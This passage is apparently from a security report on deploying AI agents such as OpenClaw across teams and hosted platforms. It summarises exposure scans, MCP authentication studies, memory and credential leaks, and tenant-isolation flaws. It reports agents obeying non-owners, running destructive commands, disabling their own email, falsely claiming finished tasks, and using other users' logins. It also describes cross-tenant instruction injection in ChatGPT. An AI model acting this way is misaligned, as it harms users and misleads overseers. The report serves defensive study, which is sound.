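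Later counts were lower. The blog longform.social cites a Censys count of 63,070 on 31 March. The newest figure is from October, when Sabin (2026) reported in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that Censys could see more than 54,000 OpenClaw control panels.

| Source of the count | Date in 2026 | Instances | What is known of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Search for two titles of the control panel |
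| Cruz | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Observations over 13 days |
| Infosecurity Magazine, on SecurityScorecard | February | 40,214 | Instances, some of which share an address |
| The Register, on SecurityScorecard | Later in February | More than 135,000 | A continuously updated count |
| longform.social, on Censys | 31 March | 63,070 | Identification from the application's replies |
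| Sabin, on Censys | October | More than 54,000 | Exposed control panels |

The blog treats the difference between 135,000 and 63,070 as a fall of about 53% in six weeks. That inference is weak because the figures come from different companies using different methods. One company may count every copy it has ever seen, for instance, while another counts only those that respond on a given day. The two later Censys figures suggest that exposure of OpenClaw stopped growing after March, if Censys counted the same thing both times.

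Sabin reports that the number of AI-related systems in general visible on the internet continued to rise over roughly the same period, growing by 63% in nine months to nearly 268,000. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports from the same research that exposure of industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery, rose by only 4%.

### What a scan can establish

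A scan of this kind shows that a computer on the internet responded like an OpenClaw control panel, but using the panel may still require a token. Most of the 21,639 instances Censys found did require one to view or operate anything, so it would be wrong to call them all "open". Still, each showed strangers a login page that its owner probably hadn't meant to publish.

A scan also doesn't establish that anyone has broken in. SecurityScorecard reported flagging 35.4% of deployments as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine gave the share as 63%. A vulnerable deployment is one that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of the 40,214 instances, or about 1.4%, to earlier breach activity, but that link doesn't show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw.

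Attackers were looking for OpenClaw gateways. Fogel and Cohen set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated one, and recorded the first probes within minutes. Within hours, some visitors were sending requests written for the gateway. This makes it unsafe to assume that a new gateway will go unnoticed for long, though one decoy can't show how many real gateways attackers entered. The scan totals may also include decoys like this one.

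Scans also miss some exposure. Many operators reportedly used Cloudflare tunnels, which can make a gateway publicly reachable without revealing the computer's own address. And as longform.social points out, closing a port removes the agent from the scan without changing its permissions. The agent can still read a harmful message and act on it.

### MCP servers as local programs and network services

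Whether an MCP server runs locally or remotely makes a large difference to its security.

An application launches and controls a local MCP server as a child process. The two exchange messages through a private operating system channel, so the server doesn't need a network address. The server usually runs with the user's permissions. Anyone able to start it could already do most of what it can do, so a password would add little protection.

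Anyone who finds a remote server's web address can list its tools and use them, unless the server requires credentials. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that the protocol's first version was designed for local use and did not require authentication for remote servers.

In March 2025 a revision of the protocol made OAuth the framework for authorizing access over the web. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account on another service without sharing the password. By then developers had already written servers for the earlier rules, and many later servers implemented only the minimum needed to work.

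### Two attempts to measure the problem

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected systems to find 28,715 possible servers, then sent each a standard opening message. They confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found only one that was not a real MCP server.

Of the confirmed servers, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without credentials, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed token or key. Zhou and colleagues looked at some of the unprotected servers, most of which were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use, but anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses.

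In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched for servers in eleven sources, including software registries and records of website certificates. Four runs in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla sent test requests to 414 of them and identified 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the developers. Of those 414 servers, 91.8% had no OAuth.

Some of the 91.8% of servers without OAuth may still require a token or key, although Padilla at one point calls them all "unauthenticated". In the one run where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, there were 106 out of 464, or about 23%.

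| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| Live servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 |
| No credential needed | 40.55% | About 23%, in one run |
| No OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% of those tested |
| Servers tested for flaws | 119 | 414 |
| Result | 325 flaws, with at least one on every server | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |

Both studies chose servers in ways that affect these results. Padilla excluded servers that refused the opening requests, including those that returned authentication errors. This would have removed many well-protected servers and so raised the share without OAuth.

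Zhou and colleagues narrowed 2,428 servers with OAuth to 119 that they could test from beginning to end. They left out, among others, 316 with strict company access controls, which may well have been safer than the rest. They also selected servers that let new applications register automatically. The most common flaws, found on 96.6% of the 119, involved this automatic registration, often because a server placed no limit on where a newly registered application could have login codes sent. The finding that every server had a flaw therefore applies to 119 servers of a particular type. For ethical reasons, Zhou and colleagues did not use the flaws to enter anyone's account.

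Neither study could cover servers on private networks, and local servers were outside their scope. Both also found that the population of servers changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third run, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Some were probably experiments that nobody intended to keep. But the most dangerous servers tended to last longer, and only 9 of the 41 with the most severe ratings (about 22%) disappeared.

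### When leaving out authentication is reasonable

Some MCP servers are public on purpose. A library might offer a tool for searching its catalogue without requiring a login, since the catalogue is already public on its website. A count of servers without authentication includes the library's server along with the one that exposed a company's customer records. Scanning for missing logins can't show whether the owner meant to allow public access.

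The safety argument for a private server can rest partly on who is allowed in, but the owner of a deliberately public server has to show that every tool is safe for any stranger to use, even with unusual requests. The owner also has to consider whether the server can reach data other than what it was built to publish.

Two of Padilla's cases illustrate this. One server searched a document collection that could sensibly be open to everyone, but a flaw let a visitor's search alter the query sent to its database. The other processed documents and had a tool for fetching web addresses. Padilla concluded from the timing of its replies that the tool could reach Amazon's metadata service. The timing suggests that the server tried to connect, but it doesn't show that credentials came back. A login would have reduced the number of people able to exploit either flaw, but the developers fixed both by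 changing what the tools would accept.

Leaving a tool open is much harder to justify when it runs commands on the server. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 such tools that required no credential. The count relies on the tools' names and descriptions, and some of the tools may run in a disposable environment where a stranger can do little damage. Still, a server should expose a command line to the whole internet only if its owner has explicitly chosen to allow it.

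### Defaults that refuse unsafe exposure

Padilla argues that the missing authentication comes from the software's defaults more than from careless developers. The easiest way to set up a remote MCP server leaves it without a login, and popular hosting platforms then give it a public address. The databases Elasticsearch and Redis once shipped with similarly open defaults. Padilla therefore recommends that MCP software require OAuth on network connections unless the operator turns it off.

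OpenClaw now enforces in code several conditions it used to assume. The gateway will not start if an operator sets it to listen beyond loopback without configuring authentication. The setup process creates a token even for a gateway that only local programs can reach. At startup, the gateway also rejects blank passwords and the sample passwords from the project's published examples, which people might otherwise copy. Operators no longer need to know about the local-network assumption, because a deployment change that breaks it produces an error.

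This startup check would not have caught January's proxy problem, because a gateway that listens only on loopback passes the check even when a reverse proxy on the same machine makes it public. OpenClaw needs the separate rule about forwarding labels for that case. Together, the two checks still don't protect an owner whose browser sends the token to a stranger, or one who still runs a version that predates them.

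An outside test covers some of what the startup checks miss. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook*, a checklist for operators who want to widen access, includes a test that an authorized connection works and an unauthorized one fails. Anyone who had tried to connect through a proxy in January, from another network and without credentials, would have found the flaw even without understanding its cause. The runbook also calls for a record, made beforehand, of who can message the agent, which tools it has and which outside accounts it can use. It recommends widening one control at a time and repeating the checks after each change.

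Unlike the startup check, the checklist relies on people following it. But even a gateway that passes both verifies only that a visitor knows the token. According to the project's documentation, anyone who presents the token to the gateway's web interface gets the operator's full access. If the design office's team shares one token, the gateway will treat each colleague as the owner.

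## From one user to many users of the same agent

The design office could replace its shared token with a separate login for each colleague. The gateway could then identify who was connecting, but the agent would still have one set of tools, one memory and one store of passwords. This was harmless on the laptop because the agent's only user was its owner, who was entitled to see everything in its memory and use every password. With a second user, none of this is guaranteed, even if the agent hasn't changed.

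Developers make the same assumption when they build models. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual chat format has a single role for "the user", so a developer who connects several people has to put all their messages under that role, with names attached. Training typically reduces people's preferences to one score, which doesn't record who gains and who loses. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues) both note that benchmarks for agents' memory also largely assume one user, so a good result on one is weak evidence of how an agent will perform with a team.

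### One agent, one set of permissions

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes which users the project's software can protect from one another. It states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's delegated authority. If the office's agent can open every client file, an intern who can send it a chat message can get it to open those files, whatever permissions the intern has elsewhere. The agent is then a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. According to the project, most failures are cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked," rather than exotic attacks.

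Operators can mistake a session key for protection against this. OpenClaw stores conversations as separate histories, called sessions, and its gateway uses the session key to match each message to a session. The key doesn't authorize the sender to do anything. Two colleagues with different sessions have different chat histories, but either can ask the agent to open the same file with the same password. According to OpenClaw's May 2026 security guide, isolating each user's sessions and memory helps privacy but doesn't give each user separate permissions on the machine.

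By default, an agent with tools can also read and search every session on the gateway, including other users' transcripts, unless it runs in a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach). Unsandboxed agents can still read a sandboxed agent's transcripts. Operators can narrow this access. OpenClaw's developers don't consider the defaults a vulnerability, because they treat everything on one gateway as inside a single trust boundary. An administrator who treats sessions as separate user accounts would be relying on a separation that the developers don't promise.

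An operator can list the people allowed to trigger the agent, but this doesn't restrict whose messages the agent reads. When someone on the list triggers it, OpenClaw by default also passes the model any quoted replies and earlier messages in the thread, including those from people who aren't on the list. A separate setting filters out those people's messages.

### Can the model keep users apart?

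If the software doesn't separate users, an operator might ask the model to do so by telling it who everyone is and what each person may see. Yang, Zhu and colleagues tested 26 models on this kind of task in simulated workplaces.

In one scenario, users with different levels of authority gave instructions that could conflict. For example, a chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asked to continue it. The model had to choose which instructions to accept. If A is the set it accepted and V is the set it should have accepted, its score was:

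F₁ = 2 × |A ∩ V| / (|A| + |V|)

If a model should accept four instructions but accepts only three of them, plus one it should refuse, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75. The score falls both when a model obeys the wrong person and when it refuses the right one. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3 and GPT-5.2 scored 57.1. Most models also carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 62%, although that of GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. This scenario needed no attacker, since colleagues often want incompatible things.

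In another scenario, the model guarded confidential information such as a salary database. Some users were entitled to it and others were not, and some of the unauthorized users lied about their permissions. Yang, Zhu and colleagues scored privacy and usefulness separately:

| Model | Privacy | Usefulness to authorized users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
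| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost no secrets, partly because it failed to answer people who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3's results show that a model can do well at both protecting secrets and answering entitled users, but an operator who saw only the privacy score would probably have chosen GPT-5.6 Sol.

Privacy also tended to weaken as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 by the tenth, so a test with one question per user would have made it look much safer than it was in a long conversation. Some of the simulated users were trying to get around the rules, so secrets might leak more slowly among honest colleagues.

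The companies and people in these tests were invented, and another language model played the users in the salary scenario. Human raters gave a sample of the cases an average plausibility score of 4.18 out of 5. Yang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that shared assistants need authorization checks outside the model. They also warn against copying their ranking of users by seniority, since a senior colleague isn't automatically entitled to a junior one's data.

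### OpenClaw agents among strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week live study, under way in February 2026, of six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, a lasting memory and an unrestricted command line, and most had working email. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but other people, whom the researchers call non-owners, could also message the agents.

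Twenty AI researchers took part and were encouraged to try to break the systems. Some agents followed instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information or ran destructive commands. Participants also found they could impersonate an owner. An agent that accepts a name displayed in a chat as proof of identity skips both authentication and authorization. One agent disabled its own email program in a dispute over confidentiality, without properly checking whether the sensitive information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

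The agents resisted some attempts, such as a request to help forge an email and some social engineering. The eleven main case studies by Shapira and colleagues show that these failures can happen, but not how often. The participants were looking for weaknesses, and the agents had almost no restrictions on their tools. The set-up was safer than many real ones in one respect, because the virtual machines kept the agents away from their owners' personal files, which an OpenClaw agent on an ordinary computer can reach by default.

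### Shared memory among well-meaning users

Choosing trustworthy colleagues would prevent much of what went wrong on the Discord servers, but not errors that spread when an agent applies one person's preferences to another person's work.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about hospital records. One user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this interpretation. A later user asks the same question, meaning the previous calendar year, and gets the wrong count. Neither user has done anything wrong, and the second has no reason to suspect an error.

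To measure the effect, they wrote 34 reasonable conventions of this kind, including rules for rounding costs and for counting patients. They paired each with up to three related tasks for another user, choosing only tasks that the agent, running on GPT-4o, completed correctly without the convention in its memory. They ran each pair three times and counted how often the convention changed the result.

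They then tried having a language model rewrite each interaction to remove personal conventions before the system saved it. If the model could not remove them safely, the system saved nothing.

| Data | Results changed | Results changed after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III hospital records | 60% | 41% |
| eICU hospital records | 71% | 33% |
| Simulated Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

Cleaning worked well in the Slack workspace because the shared memory contained only conversation. The hospital agent also saved the code it had written for earlier questions. The rewriter could delete a sentence asking for rounded costs but leave the rounding command in the saved code, and the agent later copied that code.

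The errors were often hard to notice. Before cleaning, 98% of the failures on the eICU data were wrong answers rather than missing ones. On the more complicated MIMIC-III database, 41% of failures produced no answer, which at least alerted the user.

Yang, Li and colleagues designed the conventions to cause errors when reused, so the percentages don't show how often coworkers' habits would clash in practice. They also tested only one model, released in 2024. Their results still show that an agent's memory can keep an entry but lose the conditions under which it was true, much as people can quote a safety case's conclusion without its setting. They suggest labelling each entry with its user, task and scope, and rechecking it before using it for someone else.

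### Keeping private memories separate

An agent's shared memory can also reveal one user's private information to another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent records one scientist's preferred methods in a shared store. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the scientist's unpublished project. The agent saved the methods because they were useful, and it could not tell that they were also sensitive.

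A single rule for the whole team may not solve this, because people disagree about what is private. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) tests for memory leaks using privacy labels from individual survey responses, so the same kind of fact can be private for one simulated user but not for another.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, define a basic requirement for shared memory, which they call principal-scoped retrieval. Let *M* be the memory, *q* a query, *π* the person asking and *R* the entries that a search returns. Then:

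R(q, π, M) ⊆ {m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m)}

This person must currently be allowed to see every entry *m* that the search returns. On the laptop, this requirement held automatically because the owner was in the scope of every entry.

Lin and colleagues describe an October 2026 study called MemLeak, by Mudgal and colleagues, in which the requirement failed. Its agents kept several synthetic users' memories in one pool, and a search for one user could return another's entries. Any one of three measures blocked this leak:

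- Give each user a separate memory store.
- Record who owns each entry, and search only the current user's entries.
- Check the ownership of the entries that a search returns.

Separate stores are the simplest to reason about, but they stop colleagues from benefiting from one another's work. The two ownership checks could allow some deliberate sharing if the labels are correct. None of the three measures resolves how to handle a summary based on several people's entries. Lin and colleagues say such a summary needs its own check of every entry that contributed to it.

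Permissions also change over time. Lin and colleagues propose testing an agent with a collaborator who keeps access to a project, one who loses it, and one who loses it and later regains it. An agent could fail by revealing a restricted file after a collaborator loses access, or by still withholding the file after the team restores access.

### Whose password is it?

An agent that retrieves a password from the wrong user's memory can use it as well as reveal it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) studies this problem without an attacker, using AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users whose accounts an agent can log into and change.

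They measured separately whether another user's password reached the agent, whether the agent used it, and whether the other user's account changed as a result. The probability of harm is then:

P(account changes) = P(password reaches agent) × P(agent uses it, if it does) × P(account changes, if the agent uses it)

The researchers first put 763 past logins from all the users into one shared memory. In their main configuration, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. But the agents rarely used these logins. The DeepSeek model used them in none of 60 runs when they were presented as notes from earlier tasks, and in 3 of 60 runs when they were presented as facts about the current user. A test that measured only how often the search returned another user's login would have greatly overestimated the harm.

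The researchers then tested a more dangerous case, in which they replaced one of the user's own logins with another person's valid login and varied how the memory described that login. Seven models each attempted 35 tasks with each wording. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent acted in the other person's account.

| Description of the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | GPT-oss 120B |
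|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own record, no owner named | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| The same, with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| The same, with a warning that some past sessions were for others | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| A note about an earlier session, no owner named | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| A note that names the owner within the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

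With the wording in the first row, the agent's memory listed the login as coming from "my previous sessions", which would have been true with one user. So and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that acted on this memory was arguably following instructions, since the only warning sign was a username that didn't match the person asking.

With that wording, Claude Sonnet 5 made a change in the other person's account in 15 of the 35 runs. The formula therefore gives a probability of harm of 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or about 43%. The first factor is 1 because the researchers had put the login in the agent's memory themselves. The figure underestimates the harm because it leaves out runs in which the agent only read the other person's mail.

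The last two rows differ only in whether each note names its owner. Across these and an earlier set of tasks, naming the owner reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The names also worked when usernames were phone numbers, so the agents weren't just matching similar words. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins was much less effective. It reduced misuse of unlabelled records from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek, but only from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5.

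However, labels do not enforce access control. When every note wrongly named the requester as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from an authenticated session, and using labels in addition to separate memories for each user. Labelling also reduced task completion. With correct logins in memory, each model completed three to five fewer tasks when the notes named owners.

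Checking whether the agent completed its task could miss the harm. Three of the models passed AppWorld's official checks in 29 runs while using someone else's account. In one run, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

These results come from one simulated environment, and the high rates of misuse depend on a deliberately unfavourable memory. When the user's own login was also present, misuse fell from 31 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and from 31 to 0 for Claude Sonnet 5. An office can't rely on that protection, because a new colleague may ask for something before the agent has their login.

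### Who reads the reply?

On the laptop, only the person who asked a question saw the answer. In a group chat, an agent can check the requester's permissions correctly and still show the answer to people who should not see it.

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) recounts a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity. A chief financial officer (CFO) connects an agent to a Slack channel using her own credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent confirms that the CFO has permission to open the salary files, then posts an answer that includes the chief executive's salary, which everyone in the channel can now read.

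In this scenario, the agent made two mistakes. It used the finance chief's permissions for the analyst's request, and it didn't check who else would read the reply. If only the first mistake were corrected, the agent could still reveal the answer to people without permission to see it when the finance chief asked the question herself in the same channel.

Kolhe proposes that the system identify the audience before fetching anything, and fetch only what every member may see:

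permitted data = P(reader 1) ∩ P(reader 2) ∩ … ∩ P(reader n)

Here P is the set of data that a reader is allowed to see, and ∩ keeps only what the sets have in common. If the finance chief can see the budget and the salaries but the analyst can see only the budget, the agent fetches only the budget. The model never receives the salaries, so it can't reveal them.

The rule can make an agent much less useful, because adding one person with few permissions to a large channel limits what everyone else can get there. The agent could avoid this by sending a restricted answer privately to the person who asked. The rule also needs an accurate list of readers, but people who join the channel later may read old messages. Lin and colleagues treat permission to retrieve a memory and permission to disclose it as separate checks. They cite an evaluation in which a policy that reduced leaks also made the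 agent share less permitted information.

Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells identity and access software, so he has a commercial interest in this solution. He also points to four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. All four involved an attacker who impersonated a user or had data sent to an outside address. They show that checking permissions at retrieval isn't enough, but not how often agents reveal too much to honest colleagues.

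### What OpenClaw asks of a team

OpenClaw broadened its description of its intended users during 2026. In its May documentation, OpenClaw described a personal assistant with a single user, but already allowed a company team to share an agent under certain conditions. By September, it described the supported setting as one operator or a team whose members trust each other.

| | May 2026 | September 2026 |
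|---|---|---|
| Main setting | A personal assistant with one user | One operator, or a team whose members trust each other |
| Use by a team | Acceptable if everyone is inside one trust boundary and the agent is only for business | Supported, including group chats |
| Use by people who may be hostile to one another | Not supported on one gateway | Not supported on one gateway |
| What a safety argument has to show | Only the owner can instruct the agent; a team must also show that it meets the conditions for sharing | The members trust one another with everything the agent can do and reach |

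Under the May wording, the owner of a personal assistant could support much of the safety argument by checking the gateway's settings, which show who can send messages. A team also had to give the agent its own machine and accounts and keep personal accounts off that machine, conditions an administrator can also check.

Under the September wording, the argument depends on trust between people, which is an assumption about the deployment that no test of the agent can establish. The broader wording doesn't mean that the software separates teammates more strictly. OpenClaw now lets an operator give teammates named roles that limit what their connections can do, but it describes these roles as "collaboration guardrails", not isolation. Everyone who can message the agent still shares the authority of its tools.

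Mutual trust is good evidence only about whether users are malicious. Colleagues may trust each other not to steal but still not be entitled to see each other's salaries or medical notes. People who trust each other completely can still pass on a misleading convention, as in the hospital example. A safety argument for a team therefore has to cover malice, entitlement and honest mistakes separately.

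### When sharing is reasonable

A team can still have good reasons to share an agent. An agent that remembers how one colleague solved a problem can save the next from starting again, and the team would lose that benefit if each user had a separate memory. Separate agents also mean more accounts and settings to maintain, with little gain for a team of three partners who already share all their passwords.

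The partners could accept the remaining risk, but they would first need to know that any of them can use every tool and password the agent has, that their chats may not be private from one another, and that one partner's habits may affect the answers another gets. They could also ask the agent to state its assumptions about terms such as "last year", and check important results themselves.

The partners can accept a risk to their own mail, but their consent wouldn't cover their clients. The agent also holds clients' files, which the clients may have agreed to let only certain people see, and the partners can't waive that confidentiality for them.

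For the wider office, with interns and a payroll, the case for sharing everything is weaker. The office could run a shared agent with a new mailbox, the project files that everyone may already open and no access to the payroll. The owner could keep the original assistant, with her personal accounts, for herself. The shared agent would have access to little that any colleague wasn't already entitled to use, so the safety argument would depend less on trust. If the office later added a freelancer to the chat, someone would have to check whether the freelancer was entitled to use the same material.

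## From a trusted operator to a hosted platform

The design office may decide not to run a server at all. A hosting company could run the agent instead, with the office as one of its tenants. When the agent ran on the owner's laptop, she could trust the operator because she was the operator. Now the office has to trust a company whose work it can't watch, and that company has to keep the office's data away from other tenants.

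### What the trusted operator guaranteed

The laptop's owner set the agent's permissions, installed its add-ons and read its logs, so the person who could reduce the risk would also suffer most from a mistake. Hosting divides these jobs among people with different knowledge and interests.

| Job | On the laptop | On a hosted platform |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping customers apart | Not needed | The hosting company |
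| Setting permissions | The owner | The office's administrator, using the options the platform offers |
| Installing add-ons | The owner | The administrator, the hosting company or both |
| Reading the logs | The owner | The hosting company, which decides how much the office can see |
| Giving instructions | The owner | The office's staff |
| Bearing the harm | Mostly the owner | The office, its staff and its clients |

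Suppose a client's contract appears in another tenant's chat. The hosting company has the logs but doesn't know the contract is confidential, while the office's administrator knows it is but can't inspect the company's database. The client, who has the most to lose, may not know the platform exists.

A hosting company may still be a better operator than the office. It can employ specialists and update every customer's agent at once. Many people who ran OpenClaw themselves, by contrast, were still using old versions after the project had fixed serious flaws. But one mistake by the company can also affect all its customers at once.

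Platforms often store many customers' records in one database and label each record with the customer it belongs to. The platform's programs log in to the database with the platform's own account, called a service identity. Because the account is the same whichever customer made the request, the program has to check the customer, since the database can't. Tymshare, a hosted platform, had the same problem when its compiler overwrote the company's billing records.

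Every place where the code fetches a record must include the check. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform has 300 such places and that programmers have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of forgetting the check in each. The chance that at least one place lacks it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

### Missing checks in shared code

Asana, which sells project management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 that let customers' AI tools search and update their projects. According to the security company UpGuard (2025), Asana discovered on 4 June that a bug could have exposed one organisation's data to MCP users in another. The bug appears to have been there since the release. Customers had relied on the server to give each user data only from their own organisation.

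Asana said the bug affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Asana notified every customer with a user who had tried the server, so the share was probably below 1% because few customers had adopted the month-old feature, not because Asana had contained the bug well.

There was no sign that anyone had viewed or taken another organisation's data. Asana shut the server down, corrected the code and made customers reconnect manually. It also asked them to check what they had recently retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs, so part of the clean-up depended on other customers, whose AI tools might already have copied the data into a summary.

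UpGuard praised Asana's openness, but Asana did not notify customers until 16 June, twelve days after it found the problem. Its status messages, reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the shutdown on 5 June as maintenance and did not mention a bug until the day customers were notified.

A similar gap in Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, was more about who counted as a trusted operator. People can install Dify themselves or use a cloud service that many customers share. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that Zafran Security had found four flaws, three of which could expose one cloud customer's data to another.

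One vulnerability in Dify involved users with the role of "editor", who could choose where an application sent records of its conversations. According to CIRCL's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-41947 (GCVE-0-2026-41947)* (2026), Dify didn't check whether the application belonged to the editor's own tenant. This check would make no difference if a company ran Dify only for itself, because it would appoint the editors and own all the applications. On the cloud service, anyone could register for free, so an editor might be a stranger who could have records of another customer's conversations sent elsewhere.

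Checking the tenant wouldn't have been enough to protect every file. According to SecurityBrief US, when a user attached a file to a message, Dify did check that the file belonged to the user's tenant, but not that it belonged to the user. An employee of one customer could therefore attach a colleague's file and perhaps get a chatbot to reveal its contents.

The figure in the title of SecurityWeek's *Data Exposure Flaws Threaten Dify AI Platform Used by 1 Million Apps* is the number of apps that use the platform, not the number of customers whose data was exposed. CIRCL records only a proof of concept for the editor flaw, meaning a demonstration that exploitation is possible. Dify fixed three of the flaws in version 1.14.2. The fourth still had no patch when Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, analysed the disclosure.

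### Separate containers that share a service

A platform can run each customer's agent in its own container and still leave the containers connected. In September 2026, Check Point Research reported such a flaw in ChatGPT. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, containers belonging to different accounts could exchange information through a shared internal service. A stranger could use that service to send instructions to another person's agent, which could then reveal data its owner had allowed it to read.

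OpenAI closed the connection. Security Arsenal, a security company, wrote that Check Point had demonstrated the whole attack, including reading Gmail messages, but that nobody had reported real abuse. The case shows that an engineer checking whether two tenants are separate has to examine every service that both can reach, as well as the containers.

Google's Dialogflow CX, a platform for building chatbots, had a related weakness within a single customer's account, where all the agents in a project ran in the same environment. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) reports that someone with basic permissions could use one agent to take control of the others, read their chat logs and steal credentials. A company might have thought of its public chatbot and its internal agent as separate even though it kept them in the same project.

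Researchers at the security company Varonis found the flaw, and Google fixed it between April and June 2026. An attack would have left almost no trace in the logs that customers could see, so a clean log was weak evidence that nobody had got in.

Other platforms have had isolation failures too. In July 2026 researchers disclosed an already fixed flaw in the business platform Writer that could have let an outsider take over a customer's account, according to The Hacker News' *Writer AI Flaw Could Let Agent Previews Leak Session Tokens Across Tenants* (2026). OffSeq's *Critical Cross-user and Cross-tenant compromise in Atlassian Rovo* (2026) describes a failure in Rovo, the AI assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. Misconfigured isolation reportedly made it possible to find other tenants' sessions and run code in them. The entry summarises a Reddit post. It omits how many customers were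 affected and whether anyone took data, and in late September it listed no fix.

Either the platforms or outside researchers found each of these flaws. A thief who found one would have good reason to keep it secret, so the published cases can't show how often tenants lose data.

### Published designs for isolation

OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* tells anyone hosting separate customers to give each one a complete copy of the software, called a cell. NVIDIA's Secure Agent Workspace design gives each user a virtual machine for their agent. AWS's *Agents meet multi-tenancy* describes two arrangements, a dedicated agent for each customer and a single agent that serves them all.

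| Design | What each tenant or user has alone | What stays shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's cell | Gateway, credentials, files, chat accounts, container and network | The machine, its operating system's core and its administrator | A full copy of the software for each tenant |
| NVIDIA's workspace | A virtual machine | Possibly the physical machine and the software that divides it | A virtual machine for each user |
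| AWS's dedicated agent | A copy of the agent | The provider that runs it | Less saving from scale; the agent learns from one customer only |
| AWS's shared agent | Data and tools selected by tenant | The agent and the systems beneath it | Every component must know which tenant it is serving |

OpenClaw and NVIDIA disagree about whether a container is enough to isolate an agent. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Virtual machines each have their own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. NVIDIA accepts a container for a model that only answers questions, but an agent writes and runs its own code. If that code breaks out of its container, it can reach other containers through the shared kernel. NVIDIA therefore treats a virtual machine as the minimum for agents, and a dedicated physical machine as the choice for stricter needs.

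OpenClaw accepts a tightly restricted container if the tenants trust the host machine and whoever runs it. It recommends virtual machines or stronger containers for riskier work, and separate machines for tenants who are hostile to one another or don't trust the same administrator. The two designs are therefore more similar than they first appear. But OpenClaw lets the hosting company decide how risky its tenants are, and a company that wants to save money may underestimate the risk. NVIDIA's rule is safer for a host that knows little about its customers.

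A virtual machine would not necessarily have prevented the ChatGPT flaw, because agents in separate virtual machines could still have used the same internal service. OpenClaw's cells avoid this kind of connection by not sharing a message router or chat accounts. The project has postponed both sharing features and says they need their own designs.

Separate copies use more resources. OpenClaw's *Fleet*, the manual for the program that manages cells, lists default limits of 2 GB of memory and two processors per cell. Twenty tenants who all reached their limits would need 40 GB and 40 processors, although a host that expects lighter use could provide less. The program is also experimental, manages cells on only one machine, and has no billing system or page for tenants to manage their accounts. A commercial host would have to add these missing features without undoing the separation.

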